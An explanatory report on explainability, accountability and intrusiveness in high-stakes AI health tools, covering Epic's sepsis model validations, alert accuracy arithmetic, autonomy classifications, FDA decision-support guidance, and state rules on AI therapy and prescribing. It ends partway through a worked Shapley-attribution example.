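# Explainability, accountability and intrusiveness in high-stakes AI health tools

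## What a high-stakes AI health tool is and how its output reaches a patient

AI in health care includes software that reads scans, predicts which patients will deteriorate, drafts clinical notes, adjusts drug doses and converses with people in distress. Mistakes by some of this software do little damage. A high-stakes AI health tool is one whose wrong output can seriously harm a patient's health, liberty or wellbeing, for instance through a missed infection, an insulin overdose or a needless admission to a psychiatric ward. Clinicians, ethicists and regulators commonly ask that such tools be explainable, that someone be accountable for them, and that they intrude on patients no more than necessary.

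Whether an AI health tool is high-stakes depends on the harm it can cause, not on how complicated or accurate it is. Epic Systems, an American vendor of electronic health records, offers hospitals one model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment and another that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that researchers at Northwell Health pooled independent tests of Epic's models and found that these two ranked patients about equally well. The models scored 0.62 for missed appointments and 0.65 for sepsis, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. A wrong prediction about an appointment leaves the clinic with an empty slot or makes two patients wait longer, while a wrong prediction about sepsis can leave a fatal infection untreated for hours. Stakes also depend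 on how a tool is used, so the appointment model would become high-stakes if a cancer clinic used it to decide who keeps a chemotherapy slot.

One high-stakes AI health tool is the hospital sepsis warning, which estimates every inpatient's risk of sepsis from the health record and alerts a nurse or doctor when the risk looks high. Another is the relapse monitor, which follows people with an illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder between appointments. It uses passive sensing, the continuous collection of data from phones, wearables or room sensors without any action by the patient. The software compares the patient's recent movement, sleep and phone use with their own earlier pattern and notifies the care team when the two diverge.

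In a closed-loop insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the patient needs, and a pump delivers it. A therapy chatbot answers a patient's typed messages with text from a language model, usually within seconds and without a clinician reviewing the reply before it is sent. The pump and the chatbot therefore reach the patient directly, while the sepsis warning and the relapse monitor reach the patient through a clinician.

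### From data to patient

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that evaluators should judge medical AI as part of a pathway from test to decision, because a good classifier does not help anyone on its own. The sepsis warning has the most visible pathway of the four.

The current version of Epic's sepsis model takes age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medications, procedures and past use of care from the patient's record (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The model is a mathematical function fitted to data from past patients, and it turns these inputs into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The score ranks patients and is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. The hospital chooses a threshold, and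 a score above it triggers an alert to the clinical team. The clinician may then examine the patient, order blood cultures, start antibiotics or dismiss the alert. The patient benefits only if the alert leads the clinician to provide better or earlier care than they otherwise would have.

This chain can fail at any step. The model needs a complete blood count to make accurate predictions in the first hour of care. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that, for this reason, up to 30% of patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan had no reliable score before onset. Later in the chain, an alert may reach staff who no longer have time for it. The same university paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, some weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported getting too many, according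 to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

The other tools follow the same route, with some steps missing. A relapse monitor also involves a score, a threshold and a clinician, but its data come from the patient's daily life. Unlike the sepsis model, which computes a score, an insulin pump computes a dose and delivers it without anyone reading it. A chatbot's output is its reply, which needs no threshold and is read first by the patient, though designers may add a separate detector for signs of suicidal intent, which does need one.

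### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Three figures describe how often an alert is right or wrong. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have or will have the condition. A nurse who has just received an alert mostly cares about the positive predictive value.

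The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston, with no alerts sent to staff. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the hospitalisations. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%. The figures below scale these results to 1,000 hospitalisations.

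| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Only 20 of the 140 flagged patients have sepsis, or about one in seven, even though the tool handles nearly nine in ten of the healthy patients correctly. The healthy patients are so numerous that a small rate of error among them swamps the true cases. In general:

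positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence here means the share of patients who have the condition. If one patient in five had sepsis, 56% of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. But hospitals cannot assume they will get that gain by using the tool on sicker patients. Among patients over 69, Tuttle and colleagues found more than double the overall prevalence, but specificity fell to 67.8% because many old and ill patients have signs that the model associates with sepsis. As a result, positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was slightly lower than it was overall, at 13.7%.

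Changing the threshold changes all of these figures. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy of the model on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, and 11.4% of the encounters it flagged were sepsis. A higher threshold would have caused fewer false alarms for staff but missed more patients with sepsis. Every threshold involves this tradeoff, and someone at the hospital has to choose one.

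The figures in the table also depend on the unit counted. They treat each hospital stay as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and clinicians see the alerts one at a time. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed predictions hour by hour, positive predictive value dropped to about 4%, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

### The Epic Sepsis Model, then and now

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on patients whose data the developer had not used. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of those, or 67%.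 It still raised alerts on 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. About 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

The model also added little to what doctors already knew. A warning might save patients with sepsis who have not received timely antibiotics. In the 2021 validation, the model flagged 183 such patients, 7% of all sepsis cases.

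Epic had reported much better results, with 0.76 to 0.83 on the ranking scale compared with 0.63 in Michigan. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis and its onset. The company had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. Clinicians miss some cases, and a model built this way predicts the sepsis they recognise, at the time they recognise it.

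In a study of 77,000 hospitalised adults, Michigan researchers again found that some of the model's information became available only after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, as the university reported in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% once researchers excluded everything after the order for a blood culture, so the model offers almost no early warning.

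Epic has since replaced the model with a second version, released in 2022, which uses a different kind of algorithm, lets each hospital retrain it on local patients, and adopts Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. A company spokesperson explained the change of definition in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92 for ranking, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and did better at every site and threshold. It still performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign of clinical suspicion. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

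This is a real improvement, and the 2021 figures are out of date as an assessment of Epic's current product. But Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 health care organisations still ran the original model, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one.

The new evidence is limited because all four health systems had retrained the model on their own patients and the study did not measure whether using it saved lives. Sepsis-3 also requires that a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis was never treated are counted as not having it. Results vary with the definition of sepsis, and Dutta and colleagues obtained 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85 from the same model under three accepted definitions. To reduce false alarms, Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a time. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence,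 the model's ranking performance fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, useful ones. They tested a version without local retraining at a single health system, so the drop may be smaller elsewhere.

TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test of a model that Nationwide Children's Hospital developed and Epic distributes. Across 166,943 emergency visits by children in New York, the model caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases, and 3% of its alerts were correct. Its negative predictive value, the share of unflagged children who did not have sepsis, was 99%, but sepsis was so rare that a tool that never raised an alert would have scored 99.9%. Epic replied that the researchers had used different criteria for sepsis from the model's own, and pointed to an Atlanta hospital where septic children received fluids faster after the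 model was introduced.

Sepsis warnings may still work despite poor early results. In May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a rival system from Johns Hopkins University, and its developers credit it with cutting sepsis deaths by nearly 20%, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026).

### The three requirements and where they come from

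A high-stakes AI health tool should meet requirements for explainability, accountability and intrusiveness. Explainability is the degree to which the people concerned can obtain understandable and true reasons for an output. For example, a doctor who receives a type of alert that is wrong six times out of seven will want to know what triggered it. Accountability is an arrangement in which an identified party must justify a decision, correct it and bear consequences for it. The family of a patient whom the system missed will want to know who that party is. Intrusiveness is how far a tool enters a patient's body, private life, attention or choices, and it should go no further than the tool's purpose demands.

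Health ethics had discussed all of this for years under other names, but the World Health Organization (WHO) gave the requirements their most widely recognised form. It issued its first global report on AI in health, with six guiding principles, on 28 June 2021 (WHO, 2021). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, republished the guidance in a non-binding edition. According to the principles listed in ITU (2022), those who build and use medical AI should protect patients' autonomy; promote well-being, safety and the public interest; make their systems transparent, explainable and intelligible; encourage responsibility and accountability; treat all groups fairly and leave none out; and keep the technology responsive and sustainable.

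WHO's six principles thus include explainability and accountability by name, but not intrusiveness. The closest principle is autonomy, under which WHO places privacy, confidentiality and informed consent. That leaves out much of what makes a tool intrusive, such as the burden of wearing a sensor or living with a device that keeps interrupting. In January 2024 WHO added guidance that applied the same six principles to large multi-modal models, the generative systems that can take in and produce text, images and other data. This extended the principles to tools like the therapy chatbot.

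A British commission on the regulation of AI in health care gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and reported in September 2026. According to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), people supported medical AI if it came with strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight and openness about when it plays a part in their care, and patients also wanted clear accountability when things go wrong. Participants in the accompanying workshops ranked accuracy above everything else.

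## Tools that inform clinicians and tools that act on patients

Whether a clinician decides what happens to the patient affects how explainable a high-stakes tool must be, who should answer for it and how far it may intrude. A monitoring tool, such as the sepsis warning or the relapse monitor, observes a patient and reports to a clinician, who decides what to do. In a direct intervention, the tool itself acts on the patient without a clinician deciding that case. It may give a dose of insulin, deliver an electrical stimulation, send a therapeutic message or make a final diagnosis.

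Diagnostic software can belong with software that sets doses, even though it never touches the patient, when its conclusions determine what happens next. Saenz, Harned and colleagues (2023) describe two such products in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*. LumineticsCore diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. ChestLink writes reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal, so that no radiologist needs to read them. If either system wrongly clears a patient, that patient may go home without treatment.

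### A scale of autonomy

Many tools fall between these two types. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems* (Denecke and Baudoin, 2022) places health AI on a scale from assistive systems, which analyse data or perform tasks under human supervision, to autonomous systems, which decide and act with little or no human involvement. Regulators and doctors' organisations have divided this scale into levels in different ways.

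The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a framework in 2014 that sorts software by how its output is used. Software informs clinical management when it gathers information or sets out options that nobody will act on straight away. It drives clinical management when it guides the next test or treatment, or picks up early signs of disease. It diagnoses or treats when its output leads to immediate or near-term action. The framework then assigns software to one of four risk categories, based on this use and the seriousness of the patient's condition. When the condition is critical, software that informs is in category II, software that drives, such as a sepsis warning, is in category III, and software that diagnoses or treats is in category IV, the highest.

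The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that American doctors use for billing, sorts software by how much of the doctor's work it does. Assistive software detects relevant data without analysing them, for instance by marking a spot on a scan. Augmentative software analyses or measures the data and produces a clinically meaningful result, which a physician must still interpret. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches its own conclusion without a physician taking part at the time, and it has three levels. At level I, the software offers a conclusion, and a physician must act to carry it out. At level II, it starts the diagnosis or treatment itself but alerts a physician, who can override it. At level III, it starts treatment, which goes ahead unless a physician contests it.

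The table classifies tools described so far under both schemes. A regulator could dispute some of the placements, which are based on an interpretation of the definitions.

| Tool | Device regulators' use | AMA class | Who decides the individual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Drives | Augmentative | Nurse or doctor |
| Relapse monitor | Drives | Augmentative | Care team |
| Reporting of normal X-rays | Diagnoses | Autonomous | Software |
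| Closed-loop insulin system | Treats | Autonomous | Software, within set limits |
| Therapy chatbot | Treats | Autonomous | Software |

The schemes can classify the same tool differently because they measure different things. If software tells a radiologist that a scan shows a stroke, device regulators would class it as diagnosing because treatment follows within minutes, even though the radiologist makes the final decision. The AMA's classes depend partly on how the software presents its result. A sepsis model that displays a score of 60 is augmentative, but the same model comes close to level I autonomy if it displays "probable sepsis, start antibiotics". The regulators' scheme is the better guide to how much damage an error can do, while the AMA's is more useful for deciding who is accountable, because its classes reflect who reached the conclusion and who could have stopped it.

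### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when a person approves each output before it takes effect, as when a doctor reads an alert and then orders antibiotics. A human is on the loop when outputs take effect without approval, but a person supervises the system and can stop it. A patient who wears a closed-loop insulin system is on the loop because the patient can suspend delivery but doesn't approve each dose. The pump may adjust the dose every few minutes, too often for anyone to approve each change, so insulin pumps also have built-in limits.

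In *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that clinical robots are gaining autonomy in stages and within fixed boundaries, while clinicians remain responsible for the final decision. They recommend that a system slow down, stop or return control to a person when its confidence falls, its sensor data conflict or the patient shows discomfort. This only works if someone is available to take over.

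A supervisor who is on the loop can protect a patient only if she learns of an error in time to prevent the harm. A psychologist who reads a chatbot's transcripts every Monday cannot withdraw a message it sent on Saturday night, though she can change what it sends in future, which helps later patients. This kind of review is weaker than the power to stop a system while it is acting, although developers often describe it as human oversight.

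### When a flag justifies an action

A tool that is accurate enough to prompt a phone call may be far too inaccurate to justify something more drastic. Suppose that a relapse monitor flags a patient and p is the probability that the patient is really relapsing. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who is relapsing, compared with leaving them alone, and C the cost of acting on one who is not. Acting then has an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

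pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C ÷ (B + C)

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out this threshold for medical treatment in 1975. It is lower when the benefit is greater and higher when a mistake would do more harm.

Suppose a clinic monitors 10,000 patients, of whom 1% will relapse in the coming month. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, the tool flags 80 of the 100 patients who will relapse and misses 20. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 who will not relapse. Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged patients will relapse, a positive predictive value of 7.5%.

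The clinic could phone every flagged patient or send a team to assess each one at home against their will. A call is a small burden, and if it catches a relapse early, its benefit might be 20 times that burden. A forced visit can also prevent a crisis, but it frightens people and may drive them away from care, so suppose its benefit is only three times its burden.

| Action | Benefit if right | Probability needed | Probability after a flag | Net result for all 1,070 |
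|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 20C | 4.8% | 7.5% | 80 × 20C − 990C = +610C |
| Involuntary visit | 3C | 25% | 7.5% | 80 × 3C − 990C = −750C |

C differs between the rows because a mistaken visit does far more harm than a mistaken call. The same flag prompts both, but the clinic should make the calls and not send the teams.

Staff can also apply the rule without algebra. An action is worthwhile if its benefit divided by its burden exceeds the number of false flags per true one. That number is about 12 in the invented clinic. It was six when researchers tested Epic's sepsis model in Boston at Epic's recommended threshold, so a quick bedside examination would be easily worthwhile there.

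The clinic could make the visits worthwhile in two ways. It could use a more specific tool, but at the same sensitivity the specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 97.6%. Or it could call flagged patients first and visit only those who still seem to be relapsing. If the clinician on the phone recognises 80% of true relapses and correctly rules out relapse in 90% of the others, 64 relapsing patients and 99 stable ones remain on the list. The probability of relapse is then 39%, well above the 25% needed to justify a visit. This assumes that the clinician's mistakes are independent of the tool's. The call helps because it gives the clinician new information, such as how the patient sounds and whether they have stopped their medication. If the clinician approves visits merely because the tool flagged the patients, the probability stays at 7.5%.

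The rule depends on B and C, and people will disagree about their values. Someone whom police once took to hospital in handcuffs may consider a forced visit much more harmful than the clinic does. C also changes with volume, since a nurse who has to make 1,070 calls has less time for everyone else. And 7.5% is an average, so a patient with a very high score may be above the threshold for a visit while most flagged patients are below it. Passing the threshold is also not enough for coercion, because mental health laws commonly set their own conditions for treating people against their will.

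### Alerts that work like actions

A relapse monitor that sent police to the patient's home whenever the score was high would be a direct intervention, because the police would be acting on the patient without a clinician deciding the case. Its developer might still call it a monitoring tool because the software only transmits an alert. If it were as accurate as the invented tool, police would go to about 12 wrong homes for every right one. It would be a monitoring tool if the alert went to a clinician who looked into each case before deciding whether to call anyone. Adding a call-centre worker who forwarded every alert to the police would not be enough.

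An alert that staff almost always follow is harder to classify, because a clinician still formally makes each decision. If nurses start treatment after 99 of every 100 alerts, the software has in practice taken over the decision to treat. That agreement isn't necessarily a problem, since staff should agree 99% of the time with a tool that is right 99% of the time. How often staff catch the tool's mistakes matters more, and a hospital could measure this by asking clinicians to record a judgement before they see the output, then checking how many abandon a correct judgement afterwards. If staff follow wrong alerts as readily as right ones, the hospital should compare the tool's accuracy with the threshold for the treatment itself, as it would if the software gave the treatment.

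A tool can also have too little influence. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts. The same software could therefore be close to autonomous on one ward and have almost no influence on another. Its label and design are not enough to establish whether it informs clinicians or acts on patients.

### The FDA's test for decision support software

American law regulates software that supports clinical decisions differently depending on whether the clinician can really judge its recommendations. In 2016 Congress removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency explains its interpretation of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it revised on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January.

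Software must meet four criteria to be exempt from regulation as a device. It may not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests and sensors. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

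To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended users, identify the data it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. The output should also give the clinician relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. One FDA example is software that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. It is a device because the doctor cannot see which variables influenced the recommendation or exactly which information the software used, even though the decision is not urgent and the developer has tested the algorithm.

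FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because explanations do not help if nobody has time to read them. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions, which it says grows stronger when people must act urgently. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is a device for this reason, and because it gives a specific diagnostic output. FDA may not regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease, but it does regulate software that estimates the same risk over the next 24 hours.

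Before the 2026 revision, exempt software could only offer a list of treatment options, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Developers no longer have to pad a list with poor alternatives, but a clinician may see one answer with nothing to compare it to, which makes the independent review more important.

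Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that FDA kept its overall approach to software for time-critical decisions but moved the limit on it from the third criterion to the fourth. The agency still has not defined "time-critical", so it is debatable whether the term covers a relapse monitor, whose warnings may concern the next few days or weeks. FDA counts software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily wearable readings as a device, but exempts software that uses the average daily steps of a patient with lung disease to suggest follow-up options. A monitor that predicts psychiatric admission looks more like the heart failure software.

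Software that makes recommendations to patients or carers also counts as a device under the guidance. FDA's example is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes. Other policies determine which patient-facing products the agency pursues, and Covington criticises the 2026 guidance for not addressing them. FDA's rules are therefore less clear for a chatbot that talks to patients alone than for a sepsis warning that a doctor will read.

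### Illinois's restriction on AI therapy

A therapy chatbot intervenes every time it replies, and whether a reply helps or harms depends on the patient and their state of mind. Illinois restricted these chatbots in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. Companies may not offer or advertise therapy by AI alone, and the state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

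Therapists in Illinois may use AI for administrative work and for support such as preparing notes, but patients must consent in writing if the software records or transcribes a session. Therapists may use a treatment plan drafted by AI only after reviewing and approving it. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, and they may not let it communicate therapeutically with patients, even if a therapist monitors the conversation.

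The act also forbids therapists to let AI detect emotions or mental states. This ban extends beyond direct interventions to software that only informs the therapist, for example by reporting that a client sounds depressed. The act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so it probably doesn't affect a psychiatrist's use of a relapse monitor, but it could prohibit a psychologist from using the same one.

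The case for the ban is that a person in crisis may receive a harmful reply with nobody there to notice, but many people who turn to a chatbot have no access to a therapist. The law may also push them towards less suitable products, because it applies only to services offered as therapy, and general-purpose chatbots that make no such claim can still answer people in distress. In 2025, Utah took a more permissive approach, allowing mental health chatbots but requiring companies to tell users that they were talking to AI and restricting what they could do with users' data.

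### AI prescribing in Utah

Utah has gone further than other states in allowing AI to prescribe. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain state laws for companies that want to test a product under supervision. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gave Doctronic, a health technology company, a 12-month exemption from parts of the state's rules on licensing, professional conduct and telehealth so that its AI could renew prescriptions.

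A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The software checks the label against Surescripts, an electronic network of prescription records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The pharmacist is told that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer the renewal to a physician.

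Physician involvement was due to end only in the pilot's later stages, although *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) described the pilot as having none. According to HLTH (2026), a health industry events and news company, clinicians would review the first 250 refills, then a 10% sample, and eventually carry out only random audits. Accounts of the starting requirement differ. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients, and Becker's to the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would take much longer to complete.

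About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The Hungarian news site Origo described the same arrangement in October in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). Doctronic's system has therefore remained a tool with a human in the loop.

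TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the pilot's first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the software recommended 720 renewals and sent the other 280 to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 65. They considered 193 of the 280 referrals appropriate and 87 overly cautious.

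If the state took the physician out of the loop, patients in those 65 cases would receive the medicine before anyone asked for the missing result. By the threshold rule, automatic renewal at 91% agreement is still worthwhile unless a wrong renewal does more than ten times as much harm as a right one does good. It may be worthwhile for a mild skin cream but might not be for a drug that damages the kidneys when nobody checks the patient's blood, so one overall rate of agreement cannot justify automatic renewal for a whole list of medicines.

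Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety, because the physicians judged each case on information that the AI had gathered. They might miss a symptom that the software never asked about. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether Doctronic should need access to patients' health records. The office's status report was fairly reassuring about harm, with no serious incidents and no disagreement between software and physician rated above minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that attacked the system found vulnerabilities, though the office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

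Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the agreement only after it took effect, asked the state in April to suspend the pilot. It argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The state continued the pilot but removed two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. American oversight is uneven. FDA treats a sepsis alarm as a device even though a doctor reads it, but has left a system designed to renew prescriptions by itself to one state's commerce department.

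Utah has since authorised AI to write first prescriptions as well. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne treatment through an app that analyses photographs of the patient's face and chooses among eight creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, a physician checks each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400, the app prescribes without that check, and a physician reviews its decisions weekly. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, so physicians may never see up to 90% of them. The company argues that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a mistake would do little harm and the threshold for acting is low.

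Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two more pilots announced that day. August AI will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will draw up pelvic floor exercise plans. Both pilots begin with professional review, and HealthDay reports that each company needs written approval from regulators before reducing that review. Nolla's prescriptions will all carry a clinician's name, even when no clinician has written or read them.

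## What explainability means and how explanations are produced

A clinician whose name appears on an AI prescription can judge it only if they can find out how the software reached it. Developers offer several kinds of information for this purpose and tend to call them all explainability, although a tool can provide one kind without the others.

An inherently interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its calculation and see why it produced its output. One example is a short decision tree, which asks a few yes-or-no questions in turn. In *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare*, Nasarian, Alizadehsani and colleagues (2023) point out that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, is hard to understand, and that even a plain regression becomes hard to understand as the number of terms grows.

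When a model is opaque, a second method can produce a post hoc explanation, meaning one made after the output. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, distinguish local explanations, which cover one patient's output, from global ones, which describe how the model behaves overall. These can differ: age might influence a sepsis model's scores more than any other factor across a hospital, but barely affect the score of a 25-year-old with high lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis.

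Openness about data, testing and limits means disclosing whose records the developer used, how often the tool is wrong and which kinds of patients it has not been tested on. These disclosures do not explain any particular output. A hospital could know every figure from the Boston test of Epic's sepsis model and still not know why the model flagged a particular patient.

In *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*, Markus, Kors and colleagues call a system explainable if its model is interpretable, or if it comes with an explanation that is both interpretable and faithful to the model. By this definition, neither openness nor a clear explanation that misrepresents the model is enough to make a system explainable.

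### What clinicians, patients, investigators and regulators need

A nurse who receives a sepsis alert needs a reason for it that she can check. If the display shows that a high lactate level accounts for most of the score, she can find out whether the sample was old or came from another patient. She cannot learn from an explanation of a single score how often the alerts are wrong.

Patients mostly need a plain account of the tool's result, what part it played in the decision and how to challenge that decision. For example, if a clinic calls a patient after a relapse alert, the patient may want to know that three nights of late phone use triggered the alert, so they can explain that they have a newborn at home.

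Users of therapy chatbots have different needs. *The Agony of Opacity* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) argues that severe distress makes it harder to process new information and easier to accept advice from anything that looks authoritative. Pendse and colleagues want chatbots to help users understand how replies are produced, make clear what support they cannot give, offer recourse, and prompt users to reflect on replies instead of taking them as instructions. Displaying more information may backfire by making a reply look more authoritative. Researchers rarely check whether people understand the explanations they are shown. Pendse and colleagues cite a count in which fewer than 1% of papers on explainability included a study with human participants.

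An investigator reconstructing what happened before a patient's death needs the inputs, the software version, the score, the threshold and whatever the clinician saw on the screen. If the model is interpretable, the investigator can redo the calculation. The hospital should save explanations of an opaque model's output at the time, because some explanation methods give a different result when run again.

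A regulator deciding whether to allow a product needs test results broken down by type of patient, and a description of the whole model that would reveal, for example, a dependence on billing codes that vary between hospitals. The reasons behind one patient's score are less useful to it. But if it relies on clinicians to catch errors, as FDA does when it exempts decision support software, it also has to consider what those clinicians can see about each case.

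### Points scores, saliency maps and counterfactuals

The simplest interpretable model in medicine is the points score. Developers fit a statistical model to data from past patients to give each sign a weight, then round the weights to small whole numbers. The quick SOFA score, which doctors use for patients with a suspected infection, gives one point each for fast breathing (at least 22 breaths a minute), low systolic blood pressure (100 or less) and an altered mental state. Two points or more warn of a poor outcome. If a patient scores two because of her breathing and blood pressure, those signs fully explain the warning, since nothing else added points. A doctor can also see that if either sign had been absent, there would have been no warning.

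Even so, people can easily infer too much from a readable model. Markus and colleagues found that prediction models were unstable in both the variables they included and the signs of the coefficients, so a variable may appear to raise risk in one model and lower it in another. They therefore warn against treating these variables as risk factors.

Images need another approach because a single pixel means nothing by itself. A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the output. The software computes its score for, say, a collapsed lung. It then works backwards through the network to estimate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and colours the pixels accordingly. A common variant, Grad-CAM, uses the larger patterns the network detects in its later layers. It weights each pattern by its influence on the score, adds them together and stretches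 the result over the image as a blurry heat map.

The map shows where the influential pixels are, but not what the network responded to there. Cinà and colleagues note that if the map highlights a kidney, we cannot tell whether the network has recognised the kidney or something spurious in the same place. A bright patch at the edge of a collapsed lung could mean that the network responded to the collapse, or to the drain that a surgeon had already inserted to treat it. Explanations based on health records are easier to interpret, because doctors know what "glucose" or "body mass index" means.

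A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different output. The software changes one or more values in the patient's record, reruns the model and searches for the smallest change that moves the score across the threshold. The result might read: "There would have been no alert if lactate had been 1.8 instead of 3.1." Developers can prevent the software from changing facts such as age. There are usually several counterfactuals for the same patient, and the software has to choose which to show. Markus and colleagues found that counterfactuals often failed to depict real-world relations consistently. A counterfactual that lowers only lactate may describe a patient who could not exist, and it does not show that lowering the real patient's lactate would make her safer.

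### A Shapley attribution worked through

Shapley attributions divide a prediction among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in game theory in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributed. SHAP, the usual software version, is one of the most common ways to explain predictions from health records.

Suppose that a sepsis model uses only two signs and gives these invented risks:

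| Signs present | Model's risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
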